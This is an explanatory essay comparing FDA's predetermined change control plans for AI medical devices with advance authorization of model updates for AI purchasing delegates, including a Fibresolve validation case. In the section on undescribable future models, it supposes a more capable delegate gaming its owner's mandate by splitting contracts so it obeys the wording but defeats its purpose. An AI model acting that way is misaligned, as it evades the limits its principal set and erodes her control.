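# Predetermined change control plans for medical AI as a precedent for authorizing updates to AI delegates

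## Why medical AI needed permission to change, and what that has to do with AI delegates

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is a document that the maker of a medical device submits to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with the device. It lists changes the maker expects to make once the device is on sale and describes how the maker will test and release each one. After FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. Many kinds of device can have a PCCP, but the idea grew out of a difficulty with machine-learning software, which developers improve by retraining it.

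People who use AI delegates face a similar difficulty. An AI delegate is a system that negotiates, buys or makes commitments on behalf of a person or organization. The model inside it also changes, often at a time someone else chooses. The person or organization it acts for might be able to approve future versions in advance, on stated conditions, much as FDA does with devices. This arrangement is established US law for devices but only a proposal for delegates, and no part of the device statute applies to them.

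### Three routes to market and a rule about changes

A device reaches the US market by one of three main routes, depending on its risk and on whether something like it is already on sale. In a 510(k) notification, the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed one, called the predicate. A device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate can go through De Novo classification, in which FDA determines what controls would give reasonable assurance that this new type of device is safe and effective. Premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding route, is meant for the riskiest devices and requires the maker to prove safety and effectiveness for the device in its own right.

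Whichever route the maker takes, FDA authorizes the device as it stood at review. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) summarizes the separate rules for later changes. The maker of a 510(k) device must file a new notification before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and before a major change to the intended use, meaning the medical purpose for which FDA authorized the device. The threshold is lower for PMA devices, whose makers must, with some exceptions, file a supplement to the original application for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. Smaller changes need no new submission, but the maker documents them in its own records and, for a PMA device, reports them to FDA periodically.

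The regulation's examples of a significant change are a new design, material, chemical composition, energy source or manufacturing process. Those are discrete events, and most happen rarely. But a developer may have good reason to retrain a program several times a year, and the retrained program can give a different answer on the same scan even if its screens and stated purpose stay the same.

FDA's April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, distinguished "locked" algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input, and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behavior through a defined learning process. It first learns, for example from new cases added to its training data, and then an update puts the new version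 into service. The same input can therefore produce different outputs before and after the update. Nearly all the AI software that FDA had allowed onto the market by then was locked, and FDA conceded that traditional device regulation "was not designed for adaptive AI/ML technologies".

The rule also affects locked algorithms. Use does not alter a locked algorithm, but its developer can still retrain it by hand and release the result. FDA expected many such changes, whether they involved new training data or a new architecture, to need review under its existing guidance. Companies therefore have an incentive to leave an aging model alone, which requires no filing, because improving it means filing repeatedly or saving up improvements and releasing them late. There is still reason to review updates, because retraining can make a model worse, at least for some patients, and the developer may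 not notice.

### From the discussion paper to the current guidance

FDA's proposed solution was the PCCP, which lets the agency review planned changes, and the method for making them, at the same time as the device. In 2019 the agency noted that it might need additional statutory authority to implement this approach fully, but it did not wait for Congress to grant it. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Covington, dates the first plans to as early as 2020 and describes FDA policy in those years as emerging "by precedent".

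On December 29, 2022, Congress authorized predetermined change control plans by adding section 515C, codified as *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A change that would otherwise need a PMA supplement or a new 510(k) does not need one if it is "consistent with" a plan that FDA has approved or cleared. FDA may accept a plan only if the device remains safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker cannot get a weak first version accepted by promising to fix it later. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

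Section 515C covers the PMA and 510(k) routes. FDA also authorizes plans through De Novo, using its separate powers over that route. In 2024 it expected to write controls for such devices, which might include specific requirements for the plan. For example, FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a running list of device news, recorded in June 2026 the classification of a type of radiology software whose official name ends in "With Predetermined Change Control Plan".

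The statute leaves open what a good plan contains, so FDA issued guidance, first as a draft in April 2023, then in final form on December 4, 2024, and again in August 2025. Such guidance is not binding. It describes FDA's current thinking, and a maker can take another approach that satisfies the statute and regulations. But a maker that wants its plan authorized still has good reason to follow the guidance.

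The August 2025 version of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current one, as far as FDA's published record to September 24, 2026 shows, although at least one trade guide mentions a version of February 2026. FDA's page for the guidance still showed the August 2025 text as final in late February 2026, and FDA's *Recent Final Medical Device Guidance Documents* gives the issue date as August 18, 2025. FDA's fuller list, *Devices Guidances*, had no later version in April 2026. The mistaken date may come from two other guidances on that list, on software assurance and on cybersecurity, which were reissued in February 2026. FDA had promised in the 2024 text to update this guidance's references to match an amended quality-system regulation, which took effect on February 2, 2026, but the agency's device news from late May to September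 24, 2026 lists no reissue.

That guidance applies only to devices containing AI. A separate August 2024 draft covers PCCPs for medical devices in general, and MedTech Dive reported that FDA had made finalizing it a top priority for fiscal year 2026. It was still listed as a draft in April 2026.

An authorized plan has three parts. The Description of Modifications lists the changes the maker may make. The Modification Protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change, including the results the changed device must achieve (the acceptance criteria). The Impact Assessment weighs the benefits and risks of carrying out the plan and explains how the maker will reduce the risks. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rule, which requires a new submission if the change is significant. Plans are optional, and most makers of AI devices don't have one (Eglovitch,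 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

### A delegate whose model changes in the middle of a negotiation

Suppose a bakery with three shops uses an AI delegate to negotiate a year's supply of flour. The owner is the principal, the person the delegate acts for. She has given it a mandate, which states what it may do, within what limits, and when it must ask her. It may buy up to 200 tons at no more than $520 a ton, on a contract of up to twelve months, and it must ask before agreeing to pay in advance or to buy from only one mill. She watched it handle smaller purchases for some months and was satisfied.

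Six days into the talks, the mill is offering $515. That night the model provider, the company that trains the delegate's underlying model, replaces that model with a newer one. The delegate keeps its name, its mandate and the full message history. In the morning it writes back to the mill.

The newer model may well be better, but the owner has no evidence of how it bargains over flour. It might concede sooner than the old one. It might also accept a minimum volume so large that it effectively commits the owner to a single mill, when the old model would have stopped to ask.

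Ordinary software outside the model can enforce part of the mandate, for instance by blocking any order above $520 a ton, but it cannot make the delegate negotiate a good price under that limit. If the old version would have settled at $480 and the new one settles at $510, the bakery pays $6,000 more for its 200 tons, even though the delegate has kept to every term it was given. A well-drafted mandate therefore does not solve the problem, because within its limits the owner was relying on the track record of a model no longer in use.

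A company does not sign a new engagement letter each time its law firm replaces an associate on its file. For routine purchases, that comparison may be enough to justify letting an AI delegate's model change without new authorization. But the law firm chose the new associate, supervises her and answers to the client for her work. Whether anyone has the same responsibility to the bakery when a model changes depends on contracts that the owner has probably never read.

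### Fresh, blanket and conditional consent

The simplest safeguard would be fresh consent, which means that the owner must approve each new version of a delegate before it acts for her. Device law treats a significant change in roughly the same way when there is no PCCP. The owner keeps control, but the requests take up her time and attention. If she ran five delegates and each had a new model every six weeks, she would face about 43 requests a year. Some would come in the middle of a negotiation, with the other side waiting and its offer perhaps about to lapse.

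She would also be poorly placed to judge an update. FDA bases its decision on test results that the maker had to produce, and it employs people who can read them, while the owner might get only a release note. She will probably start approving everything, and then asking for fresh consent takes up her time and does little to protect her. Refusing also won't help if the provider has already withdrawn the old version.

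With blanket consent, by contrast, she agrees once, at the start, to all later versions. Nothing interrupts a negotiation, and she gets every improvement on the day of release, including security fixes she would be foolish to delay. But she gives up any say in how her business bargains. The provider decides when to change the model and what to test first, and few of its many customers share her need to buy flour. If an update is bad for her, she finds out only from contracts she has already signed.

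Device law gives makers something like blanket permission only for small changes, which they may document without a new submission. It has never extended that freedom to changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The PCCP falls between these two treatments. The equivalent for a delegate would be an advance authorization, meaning consent to later versions that meet stated conditions. The bakery owner might agree that a new version can take over if, in practice negotiations, it gets prices close to the current version's and stops to ask wherever the mandate requires it. If the new version fails, the old one stays and she is told.

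FDA's practice suggests how someone could consent to an update that does not exist yet. When FDA authorizes a device, the later versions have not been made, but FDA reviews the plan for them, including its list of changes and acceptance criteria. FDA even classes an authorized PCCP as "a technological characteristic of the authorized device". A principal could likewise consent to a written description and a test, both of which she, or someone she trusts, can examine beforehand.

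The value of that consent depends on how well the description and the test capture what matters about the later version. The maker of a program that finds skin lesions can say fairly precisely what retraining on more images of the same kind will involve. The bakery is in a worse position because its delegate relies on a general-purpose model that another company may replace outright, for reasons unrelated to purchasing and perhaps without saying much about what changed.

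FDA has begun to face the same problem in medicine, where makers now build devices on foundation models, large general-purpose models that other companies train and update. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. As Covington summarizes it, the device maker remains responsible for evaluating the finished device, even if another company trained the model inside it. FDA asks how makers could detect and respond to an outside developer's updates, and mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file information about their models with FDA. Device makers could then cite that information, with permission, in their own submissions. The paper touches on systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own, but proposes no separate framework for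 them. The paper is for discussion only and does not set policy. FDA took comments on it until October 19, 2026.

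## Listing the permitted changes in advance

The plan's list of permitted changes is called the Description of Modifications. In slides on its draft guidance, FDA described it as what "a manufacturer intends the algorithm to become as it learns". For each entry, the manufacturer states which part of the device will change, why, and how the device will perform afterwards. "We will retrain the model on X-rays from additional hospitals to raise its sensitivity from 88% to 92%" is closer to what FDA has in mind than "We will improve the model", which is too vague, though a real entry would be much longer.

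FDA recommends listing a limited number of specific changes, each of which the maker can verify and validate. Roughly, this means the maker can check that the changed software meets its specification and does its job for its users. Each listed change should point to a particular test in the Modification Protocol, so a change that nobody knows how to test doesn't belong on the list.

FDA wants a short list because it makes review efficient. The maker also has reason to keep it short, since FDA must be satisfied with the device including every listed change. If problems with the plan remain unresolved, FDA may authorize the device only after the maker withdraws the plan. But if the list is too short, the maker will soon want changes that aren't on it, and adding them generally takes a new submission. The maker therefore has to predict fairly well what it will want to change over the next few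 years. It can leave out small changes, because a PCCP covers only changes that would otherwise need a submission.

### What may go on the list

FDA names three types of change that may be suitable for a plan. The first is an improvement in measured performance from retraining on new data from the same patient population, with the same type and range of input signal. The second is a change to the device's inputs. For example, a program that reads images from one make of scanner might be extended to other makes, or might also take the patient's age into account. This type includes updates to compatible hardware, operating systems and cloud infrastructure. The third covers certain changes to the device's use and performance, such as retraining the model for a subpopulation of the patients it already covers, once the maker has enough data on them.

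Two hypothetical cases in FDA's guidance show how listing a change in advance can determine whether it needs a new submission. In one, software recommends ventilator settings, and the maker has listed retraining for patients with a particular condition, so it may release the retrained model without asking FDA again. In the other, software helps clinicians take ultrasound images of the shoulder in adults and children. The maker retrains it and wants to advertise better performance in some of the children. This requires a new submission, even though the device already covered those children, because the maker hadn't listed the change.

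The maker must also state whether software will implement the changes automatically or a person will take part, for example by reviewing the retrained model before release. FDA is willing to consider automatic changes but regards them as more complex, and suggests that makers set boundaries on them.

The maker can also choose whether to change every device on the market in the same way or adapt each to its own hospital or patient. The ventilator software is adapted locally, since the maker installs the retrained model only at the sites it suits. For local changes, the plan must specify what conditions justify the difference. Local adaptation also makes testing harder, because many versions may be in use and a good result for one doesn't show that the others work well.

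Last, the maker declares how often the device will be updated. This can range from once a year or less, which leaves the device locked most of the time, to continuous adaptation as the device receives new data.

### Why a better monitor can fall outside the plan

Congress requires changes under any plan to keep the device within its intended use. FDA generally expects them to stay within the indications for use too, meaning the condition and patients the device is meant for. It allows some exceptions, such as naming an additional device or component that can be used with the original.

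FDA's reason is that most changes to the indications would be hard to assess in advance. When it authorizes a device, it judges whether the device is safe and effective for a stated purpose. A program's success at detecting one condition is weak evidence that it can detect another, and the tests in the plan were designed for the first condition.

The guidance illustrates this with a hypothetical patient monitor for intensive care. The software reads signals such as the electrocardiogram and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when it detects patterns that occur at the onset of physiological instability. The maker's plan lists retraining on more data to reduce false alarms. The monitor's sensitivity, the share of real episodes it catches, may not fall more than a set margin below the original device's.

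In the FDA's first scenario, the maker retrains the model and tests it as the plan requires. False alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin. The maker can release the new version, update the labeling and tell users, without a new submission.

In the second scenario, the maker again retrains the model with more data. The false alarm rate and sensitivity stay the same, but the maker notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins and wants to add this to the indications for use. FDA says this requires a new submission, because the plan didn't mention prediction and contained no methods for measuring how well the software predicts a future state.

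Most clinicians would presumably prefer the second monitor because its earlier warning leaves more time to act and the model is no worse at the old task. It did nothing to reduce false alarms, which was the plan's stated aim, but FDA's reasoning doesn't depend on that. A plan that only set a minimum level of performance would have allowed this version. The list restricts the maker to certain kinds of change, even when nothing gets worse. Here, a false prediction might lead a doctor to treat a stable patient, and nobody has measured how often that would happen.

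The skin lesion case in the same guidance looks more permissive. This software analyzes images of skin lesions to help a primary care provider reach a diagnosis, and FDA first authorized it for one specific camera. Its plan lets the maker extend it to other phones and tablets if they have a two-dimensional camera that meets minimum specifications and the software performs well enough on them. The maker later adds two smartphones without a new submission. As FDA summarizes it, the plan describes suitable phones by their properties rather than by model, so some phones that qualify might not have existed when FDA authorized the plan.

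The same plan doesn't cover a thermographic camera, which records heat, because the maker never listed that technology. It also doesn't allow a version for patients that would tell them when to see a dermatologist. The analysis of the lesion would be the same, but patients rather than clinicians would read it, and the plan didn't cover the risks of that. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe the same limits and outcomes for the monitor and the skin lesion software in the August 2025 reissue.

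### What a principal could list for a delegate

Nobody has set rules for what an advance authorization for an AI delegate should list. If the bakery owner followed FDA's approach, she would list the changes she would otherwise want to be asked about and could leave out trivial ones, such as a new layout for the delegate's reports. She would also list only changes that fit the delegate's purpose. If the delegate buys flour, the list could cover improvements to how it does that, but she would have to agree separately before it started selling the bakery's surplus bread.

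FDA has begun to consider a similar list for medical devices that use generative AI. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that such a device may change through its underlying model, prompts, retrieval method, guardrails, user interface, or the logic that coordinates its steps. The agency hasn't decided how to treat each kind of change. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the options in the agency's August 2026 discussion paper range from a note in the maker's own records to FDA authorization before the change, with PCCPs as one possible mechanism.

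Changes to a delegate's prompt or tools are the easiest to describe in advance. The prompt is the standing instruction that the software gives the model before any conversation begins, and the firm that sells the delegate can show the owner the old and new wording. Tools connect the model to other software, such as a price feed or an order form, and a description can state what the delegate may read or do through each one. An entry might permit "additional sources of published flour and wheat prices, read-only", much as the skin lesion plan allows any phone with a good enough camera. It wouldn't cover a tool for paying invoices, because that would give the delegate a new power, which the owner should decide on when she writes the mandate.

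Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, is the closest parallel to the retraining in FDA's cases. The owner could name the starting model, the source of the examples, the aim and the frequency, as in "training the present model on completed purchases of flour and sugar, to get better prices, at most four times a year". But she could not read the resulting model the way she reads a prompt, and it might learn behavior that nobody intended. If the cheapest contracts among the examples also had the largest minimum volumes, the model might learn to accept such volumes, and the bakery could end up committed to buying from a single mill.

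A minor model release is harder to describe in advance, because the provider makes it and may reveal little about what went into it. The owner can list "later releases in the same series" as a permitted change, but this identifies the releases only by name. The provider decides which releases belong to the series, and it might change the training data or method without noticeably changing the version number.

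She can say almost nothing in advance about a new model generation except that it will probably be more capable. The FDA would be very unlikely to accept a device plan that described a change only as a better algorithm to be chosen later.

This list ranks changes by how well someone can describe them, not by how much they matter. Adding the three words "close deals quickly" to the prompt could cost the bakery more than a new model would, so the owner would still want tests for the changes at the top of the list.

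The owner would also need the other declarations that FDA asks for. A provider's update usually reaches all its customers at once, but a delegate that keeps notes on its past deals changes separately for each customer. The owner might welcome the notes and still want to know when they start to affect what the delegate offers.

Some changes in behavior may not match any entry on the list of permitted changes. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that a generative device's performance may drift even when nobody has made a discrete modification. A bakery's delegate might likewise bargain differently because the mills changed how they write their offers. The list offers no protection against that, so the owner would have to notice it from the delegate's results.

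### Can anyone describe a model that does not exist yet?

A new general-purpose model, at the bottom of the ranking, may bring abilities that neither the owner nor the model's developer predicted. One objection to advance authorization as a whole is that, if it covers such models, it amounts to blanket consent.

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper provides some support for this. In it, FDA suggests that PCCPs may help with some changes to generative devices but acknowledges, in Hall Render's summary, that such changes "may be difficult to fully prespecify". Prespecifying changes would be at least as difficult for a delegate whose model another company can replace.

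New abilities are a problem for the list because people write permissions with a particular system in mind. The bakery's owner told her delegate to ask before buying from only one mill. The old model either asked or kept two suppliers. A more capable one might find that it can sign a large contract with one mill and a token contract with another, which satisfies her wording but defeats its purpose. She didn't forbid this, because the delegate she knew had never tried anything like it. The monitor that began to predict instability is a milder example of this problem, and there the maker at least had to ask FDA before advertising the new ability. A delegate has no equivalent of a device's indications for use, so a new model may use a new ability in its next negotiation without asking first.

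The best reply to the objection is that the owner can describe what the delegate may do instead of describing the model that runs it. She could permit it to request quotes, compare them, make offers within the price limit and accept contracts of up to twelve months, and require it to ask about everything else. Any later model could take over if it kept to those actions and passed the agreed tests. The skin lesion plan similarly sets requirements for a phone's camera but not for the rest of the phone.

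FDA is leaning in this direction for generative devices. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the discussion paper, under which evaluation would cover "the final user-facing device" as people will use it, not the foundation model alone. FDA compares this with assessing a clinician, whom nobody tests on every case she may meet. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists abilities FDA might test, including staying within scope when a user tries to push the device out of it and stopping for human approval before an irreversible action. Both tests would make sense for a purchasing delegate, and neither depends on how a developer built the model.

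Some in industry want even narrower descriptions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), objects to judging devices on "generalized" competence. It asks FDA to identify the clinical tasks that a device must perform safely, such as gathering information about a patient or recognizing when to escalate. For the bakery, that would mean separate entries for comparing quotes, negotiating the price and knowing when to ask the owner, which are easier to test than a claim that the delegate is a good negotiator.

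However, a list of what the delegate may do doesn't show the owner what has stayed the same after an update. When a maker retrains a monitor on more data of the same kind, much of the device stays as it was, so FDA can reasonably expect the new version to resemble the old one even in situations that the tests don't cover. If a provider replaces a delegate's whole model, the owner has much less reason to expect that. She has to rely almost entirely on the tests, which can't cover every message a mill might send.

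The approach also works better for orders than for messages, because software outside the model can block a forbidden order but has a much harder time judging plain English. A delegate that tells the mill "we could go a little higher if we had to" has taken no forbidden action, but it may have cost the bakery several thousand dollars. The owner can write "do not reveal how much we are willing to pay", but someone still has to decide which sentences break that rule. FDA faces a similar problem. Lenz criticizes the discussion paper for not explaining how makers of generative devices should write the requirements that acceptance criteria would be based on, and argues that this question should come first.

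Leaving the model less to decide can reduce the problem. Innolitics describes UpDoc, a product FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol, used under a clinician's supervision. There is little experience with such designs, and MedTech Dive reported after the August paper that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, which seems to conflict with UpDoc's clearance. A bakery could copy the design by using fixed rules to set each offer and the model only to write the messages. Replacing the model would then matter much less, but the owner would lose most of the benefit of a better negotiator, which may be why she wanted a delegate.

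For now, a cautious principal could reasonably list prompt and tool changes that add no new powers, along with fine-tuning of a named model. She could also include minor releases, based on a description of behavior and a demanding test. New generations are probably best left off the list, so that each one needs fresh consent, just as a medical device needs new authorization for a significant change outside its plan. She would still avoid most interruptions. If one release in four were a new generation, requests from five delegates would fall from about 43 a year to about 11, provided that she could keep using the old model while she decided.

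## Testing a changed device against criteria fixed beforehand

In *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, FDA's MiRa Jacobs said the Modification Protocol provides "the how to support the what", where the "what" is the list of permitted changes. The protocol's four components are data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.

For each change, FDA expects the maker to produce the same evidence it would otherwise have submitted to the agency. Under a plan, the maker keeps this evidence in its files, and FDA does not review it before release. The company that wants to release the update also judges whether it passed. The protocol therefore has to settle in advance most of the questions a reviewer would have raised.

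### Data and retraining

Developers of machine-learning software usually divide their data into three sets. They fit the model to the training data, choose among settings with the tuning data, and measure the finished model on the test data. A model can score well on the cases it was fitted to and still do badly on other patients, a problem called overfitting. FDA therefore recommends that the maker sequester the test data, meaning that nobody can use them to develop the software. The protocol explains how the maker will separate the data at the start and keep developers away from the test set during retraining.

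Keeping test data sequestered is harder if the maker reuses the test set. Developers who never see a test case can still learn about the set from the scores, for example by keeping ideas that scored well and dropping those that scored badly. This danger grows with the number of updates. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) notes that reuse is tempting when labeled data are expensive, as they often are in medicine. FDA asks how the maker will address the danger but doesn't prescribe a method.

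The patients in the data should also resemble those on whom doctors will use the device in age, sex, race and severity of disease, with enough people from each important subgroup. FDA expects makers to collect new data for their updates. It also wants them to explain how newer cases will supplement or replace older ones, so that the results reflect current patients and care.

Each test case needs a correct answer to compare with the software's answer. FDA calls the method for determining the correct answer the reference standard. If clinicians provide the correct answers, the protocol states how many clinicians will take part, what qualifications they need, what information they will see and how they will settle disagreements.

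A maker that departs from its stated reference standard can no longer rely on the plan. In one of FDA's hypothetical cases, the maker of the ventilator software retrains its model for the patients on its list, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. It needs a new submission, even though the list covered the change. Otherwise, a maker could redefine the correct answers after retraining to favor the new model.

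For retraining, the maker identifies in the protocol which parts of the software may change and by what method. If it plans to change the model's architecture, such as the number of layers in a neural network, it gives a reason for each change. It also states what will trigger retraining, such as a certain number of new cases, drift in the data or a set date.

### Performance evaluation and what happens after a failure

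For each change, the protocol specifies the study design, the measures, the statistical test and the acceptance criterion. The criterion depends on the purpose of the change. In FDA's hypothetical cases, the shoulder ultrasound software must improve significantly in both sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the condition whom the software correctly clears). The skin lesion software must perform as well on a new phone as on the original camera. The maker of a device that highlights possible cancers during imaging may make it faster if sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels.

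Makers can usually raise sensitivity by having the software flag more cases, but this lowers specificity. FDA therefore asks how the maker will show that improving one has not lowered the other too much. The maker must also check the specifications it did not intend to change, and FDA suggests testing difficult cases and high-risk subgroups separately.

The new version has to be compared with both the original device and the most recent version. Comparing it with the most recent version can reveal a sudden drop in performance, while comparing it with the original can reveal a loss that built up over several updates, even if no single drop looked serious.

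If a change fails its criterion, the maker records the failure and does not release the change, and FDA wants the protocol to state this explicitly. The maker may repeat the test only if it investigates and finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. Presumably a corrupted data file would justify a repeat but a disappointing score would not.

This rule stops the maker from loosening the criterion after seeing the result, but the maker can still retrain the model and test another version. A pass on the sixth attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first, especially if the test data is the same, and only the record shows how many attempts there were.

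### Linking each change to its test

A plan that covers several changes can easily include a thorough test for one and only a vague promise for another. To prevent this, FDA suggests a traceability table with a row for each change and a column for each component of the protocol. In the agency's sample table, three changes share the same update procedures, but each has its own method of retraining and evaluation.

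One of FDA's hypothetical devices flags chest X-rays that may show a misplaced feeding tube. Its maker wants to increase sensitivity and to support additional X-ray machines. With invented figures, the table for this device might look like this:

| Listed change | Data | Retraining | Performance evaluation | Update procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise sensitivity from 88% to 92% | New X-rays from more hospitals, with a separate test set | Retrain the existing model | Sensitivity of at least 92%; specificity at most 2 points lower | Method A |
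| Support a second make of X-ray machine | Test X-rays from the new machines | None | Results equivalent to those on the present machines | Method A |

A reviewer can see at once if a change has no test. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published its own document on PCCPs in August 2026. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the forum suggests a similar link between changes and tests, and divides a plan into three parts much like FDA's.

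### The combined effect of several changes

The traceability table covers changes one by one, but a patient may encounter a device that has had all of them. In the Impact Assessment, the maker first compares the unchanged device to a version with each change alone, and considers any risk of bias against some patients. FDA then wants the maker to discuss how the changes affect one another and what happens if it makes them all.

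In the feeding tube example, retraining might teach the model to rely on fine detail that the current machines show clearly. The retraining could raise sensitivity and pass its test. The second make of machine might produce less detailed images that the original model could still read well enough, so adding that machine could pass its test too. But the retrained model might do badly on the new machines. The maker would discover this only by testing the two changes together.

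The maker writes the Impact Assessment before the changes exist and so can only predict such problems. The tests in the protocol must check whether the predictions were right, and FDA wants them to cover the whole device, both after each change and for the planned changes in aggregate. The work grows quickly with the number of planned changes, since ten optional changes can combine in more than a thousand ways, and no maker will test them all.

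### The non-inferiority test

A maker often needs to show that a new version is not meaningfully worse than the old one. Finding no statistically significant difference between them does not show this, because a small study often fails to detect a difference that exists. If that were enough, a maker could pass by testing too few patients.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new version. Let R be the true sensitivity of the reference version and N the true sensitivity of the new one. Let M be the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss the test will tolerate. The test starts by assuming that the new version is unacceptably worse:

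N − R ≤ −M

To pass, the maker must have enough evidence to reject that assumption in favor of the alternative:

N − R > −M

The true values are unknown, so the maker estimates the difference from the test cases and calculates a confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. The new version passes if the lower end of that interval, L, is greater than −M.

Suppose the margin is 3 percentage points and the new version appears to be 1 point less sensitive than the old one. In a large study, the interval for the difference might run from −2.5 to +0.5. The new version passes, because −2.5 is above −3. In a smaller study with the same estimate, the interval might run from −5 to +3, and the new version fails. Its true loss of sensitivity may still be within the margin, but the maker hasn't tested enough patients to show it.

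Someone has to judge how many additional missed cases would be acceptable in return for the update's benefits, because statistics alone can't determine the right margin. In FDA's hypothetical example of an intensive care monitor, the margin is a placeholder, "z%", and the agency adds that a real plan should give specific criteria whenever possible.

### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve, a program from the company IMVARIA, analyzes CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease of the lungs. Doctors find IPF hard to distinguish from the more than 200 other interstitial lung diseases, and sometimes resort to a surgical biopsy, which is risky for these patients. The program labels each scan either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive", and specialists consider the result alongside other evidence.

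*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that IMVARIA made under a PCCP. The plan allows a new model architecture, new training data, and additional inputs alongside the scan. FDA cleared the plan on November 7, 2025, through a separate 510(k) that added it to the device, according to the agency's clearance letter (FDA, 2025), although the paper reports that FDA authorized the plan along with the original device.

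Version 1 is a convolutional neural network, which looks for patterns by passing small filters over the scan. Version 2 adds a vision transformer, which divides the scan into patches and weighs how each patch relates to all the others. The transformer also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (FVC), the amount of air someone can force out after a full breath. The program then combines the two models' results, or uses version 1 alone if the patient's record lacks these additional inputs.

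The developers trained the new component on the same patients they had used for version 1. They then tested both versions on 300 other patients from two US centers, 83 of whom had IPF. Specialists had already diagnosed these patients, with surgical tissue available in 94.7% of cases.

This was a paired comparison, since both versions analyzed the same patients. An unusually difficult set of patients would affect both, so the difference between them depends only on the cases where they disagree. To calculate the confidence intervals, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples from the 300 patients, 3,000 times in all, and calculated the difference in each sample. These were the results:

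| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan set a margin of 10 percentage points for both measures. The lower ends of the intervals were −1.2 and −0.5, so version 2 passed and would have passed even with a margin of 2 points. For patients like these, the study is good evidence that the update did little or no harm overall.

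The result is much weaker evidence of improvement, because both intervals include zero. The two versions agreed on 290 of the 300 patients. The published percentages imply that version 2 was correct for eight of the other ten and version 1 for two. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine. All of the net gain in specificity came from patients whose lung disease the specialists had been unable to classify. Without those patients, both versions had a specificity of 90.2%.

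The study also can't show which part of the update helped, or whether one part did harm that the other offset, because Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues tested the new architecture and additional inputs only in combination. They call the update a single modification, but the plan lists the two changes separately. They explain that isolating the effect of each input would require building further versions outside the plan's present scope. Patients will get the combination, so this limitation matters more for planning version 3 than for deciding whether to release version 2. FDA's public summary of the plan has a separate row for each type of change, with nearly identical risks and tests, but no row for changes made together.

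The fallback is sensible because a patient who has not had a breathing test still gets a result from the version that FDA reviewed, and the study tested the program in the form that hospitals would use. The fallback made the two versions look slightly more alike, because 29 of the 300 patients had no FVC measurement and version 1 analyzed them in both arms. Among the remaining 271, the gains were a little larger, at 4.0 points for sensitivity and 1.5 for specificity. In the training data, 37% of patients lacked the additional inputs. A hospital with records like those would use the fallback far more often than the study did, and would gain less from the update.

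### How much loss the criteria would have allowed

Version 2 did so well that the size of the 10-point margin did not affect the result, but it would matter for a worse update. The margin alone would have allowed sensitivity to fall from version 1's 41.0% to 31.0%, a loss of about a quarter of the detections, or roughly 8 of the 34 patients whom version 1 correctly identified.

The new version also had to exceed fixed thresholds of 30% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity. The sensitivity threshold was only one point below the lowest value the margin allowed. The specificity threshold was stricter than the margin, which allowed values as low as 76.6%.

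The sensitivity floor was also harder to meet in this study than the 30% figure suggests, because a version has to be significantly above 30%. With 83 IPF patients, that takes about 33 correct detections (40%), only one fewer than version 1 made. But this protection depends on the small sample. With 1,000 IPF patients, a sensitivity of about 33% would be enough.

Even here, the criteria could have allowed an update that looked worse on both measures. Suppose the two versions' results had been swapped, so that the update found three fewer IPF patients and gave three more false alarms. The interval for sensitivity would then have run from −9.1 to +1.2, and the interval for specificity from −3.7 to +0.5. Both lower ends are above −10, and version 1's figures, which the update would then have had, meet the fixed requirements. If the update also passed the plan's subgroup checks, IMVARIA could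 have released it.

The researchers based the margin on the lower end of version 1's confidence interval for sensitivity, which was 31.0%. This is partly reasonable, since version 1's true sensitivity might have been that low. But a smaller original study would have produced a wider interval and therefore a more lenient margin, although missing a case of IPF would have been just as serious. The same reasoning would have given a margin of about 5 points for specificity, since the lower end there was 81.5%, yet the plan used 10 points for both measures.

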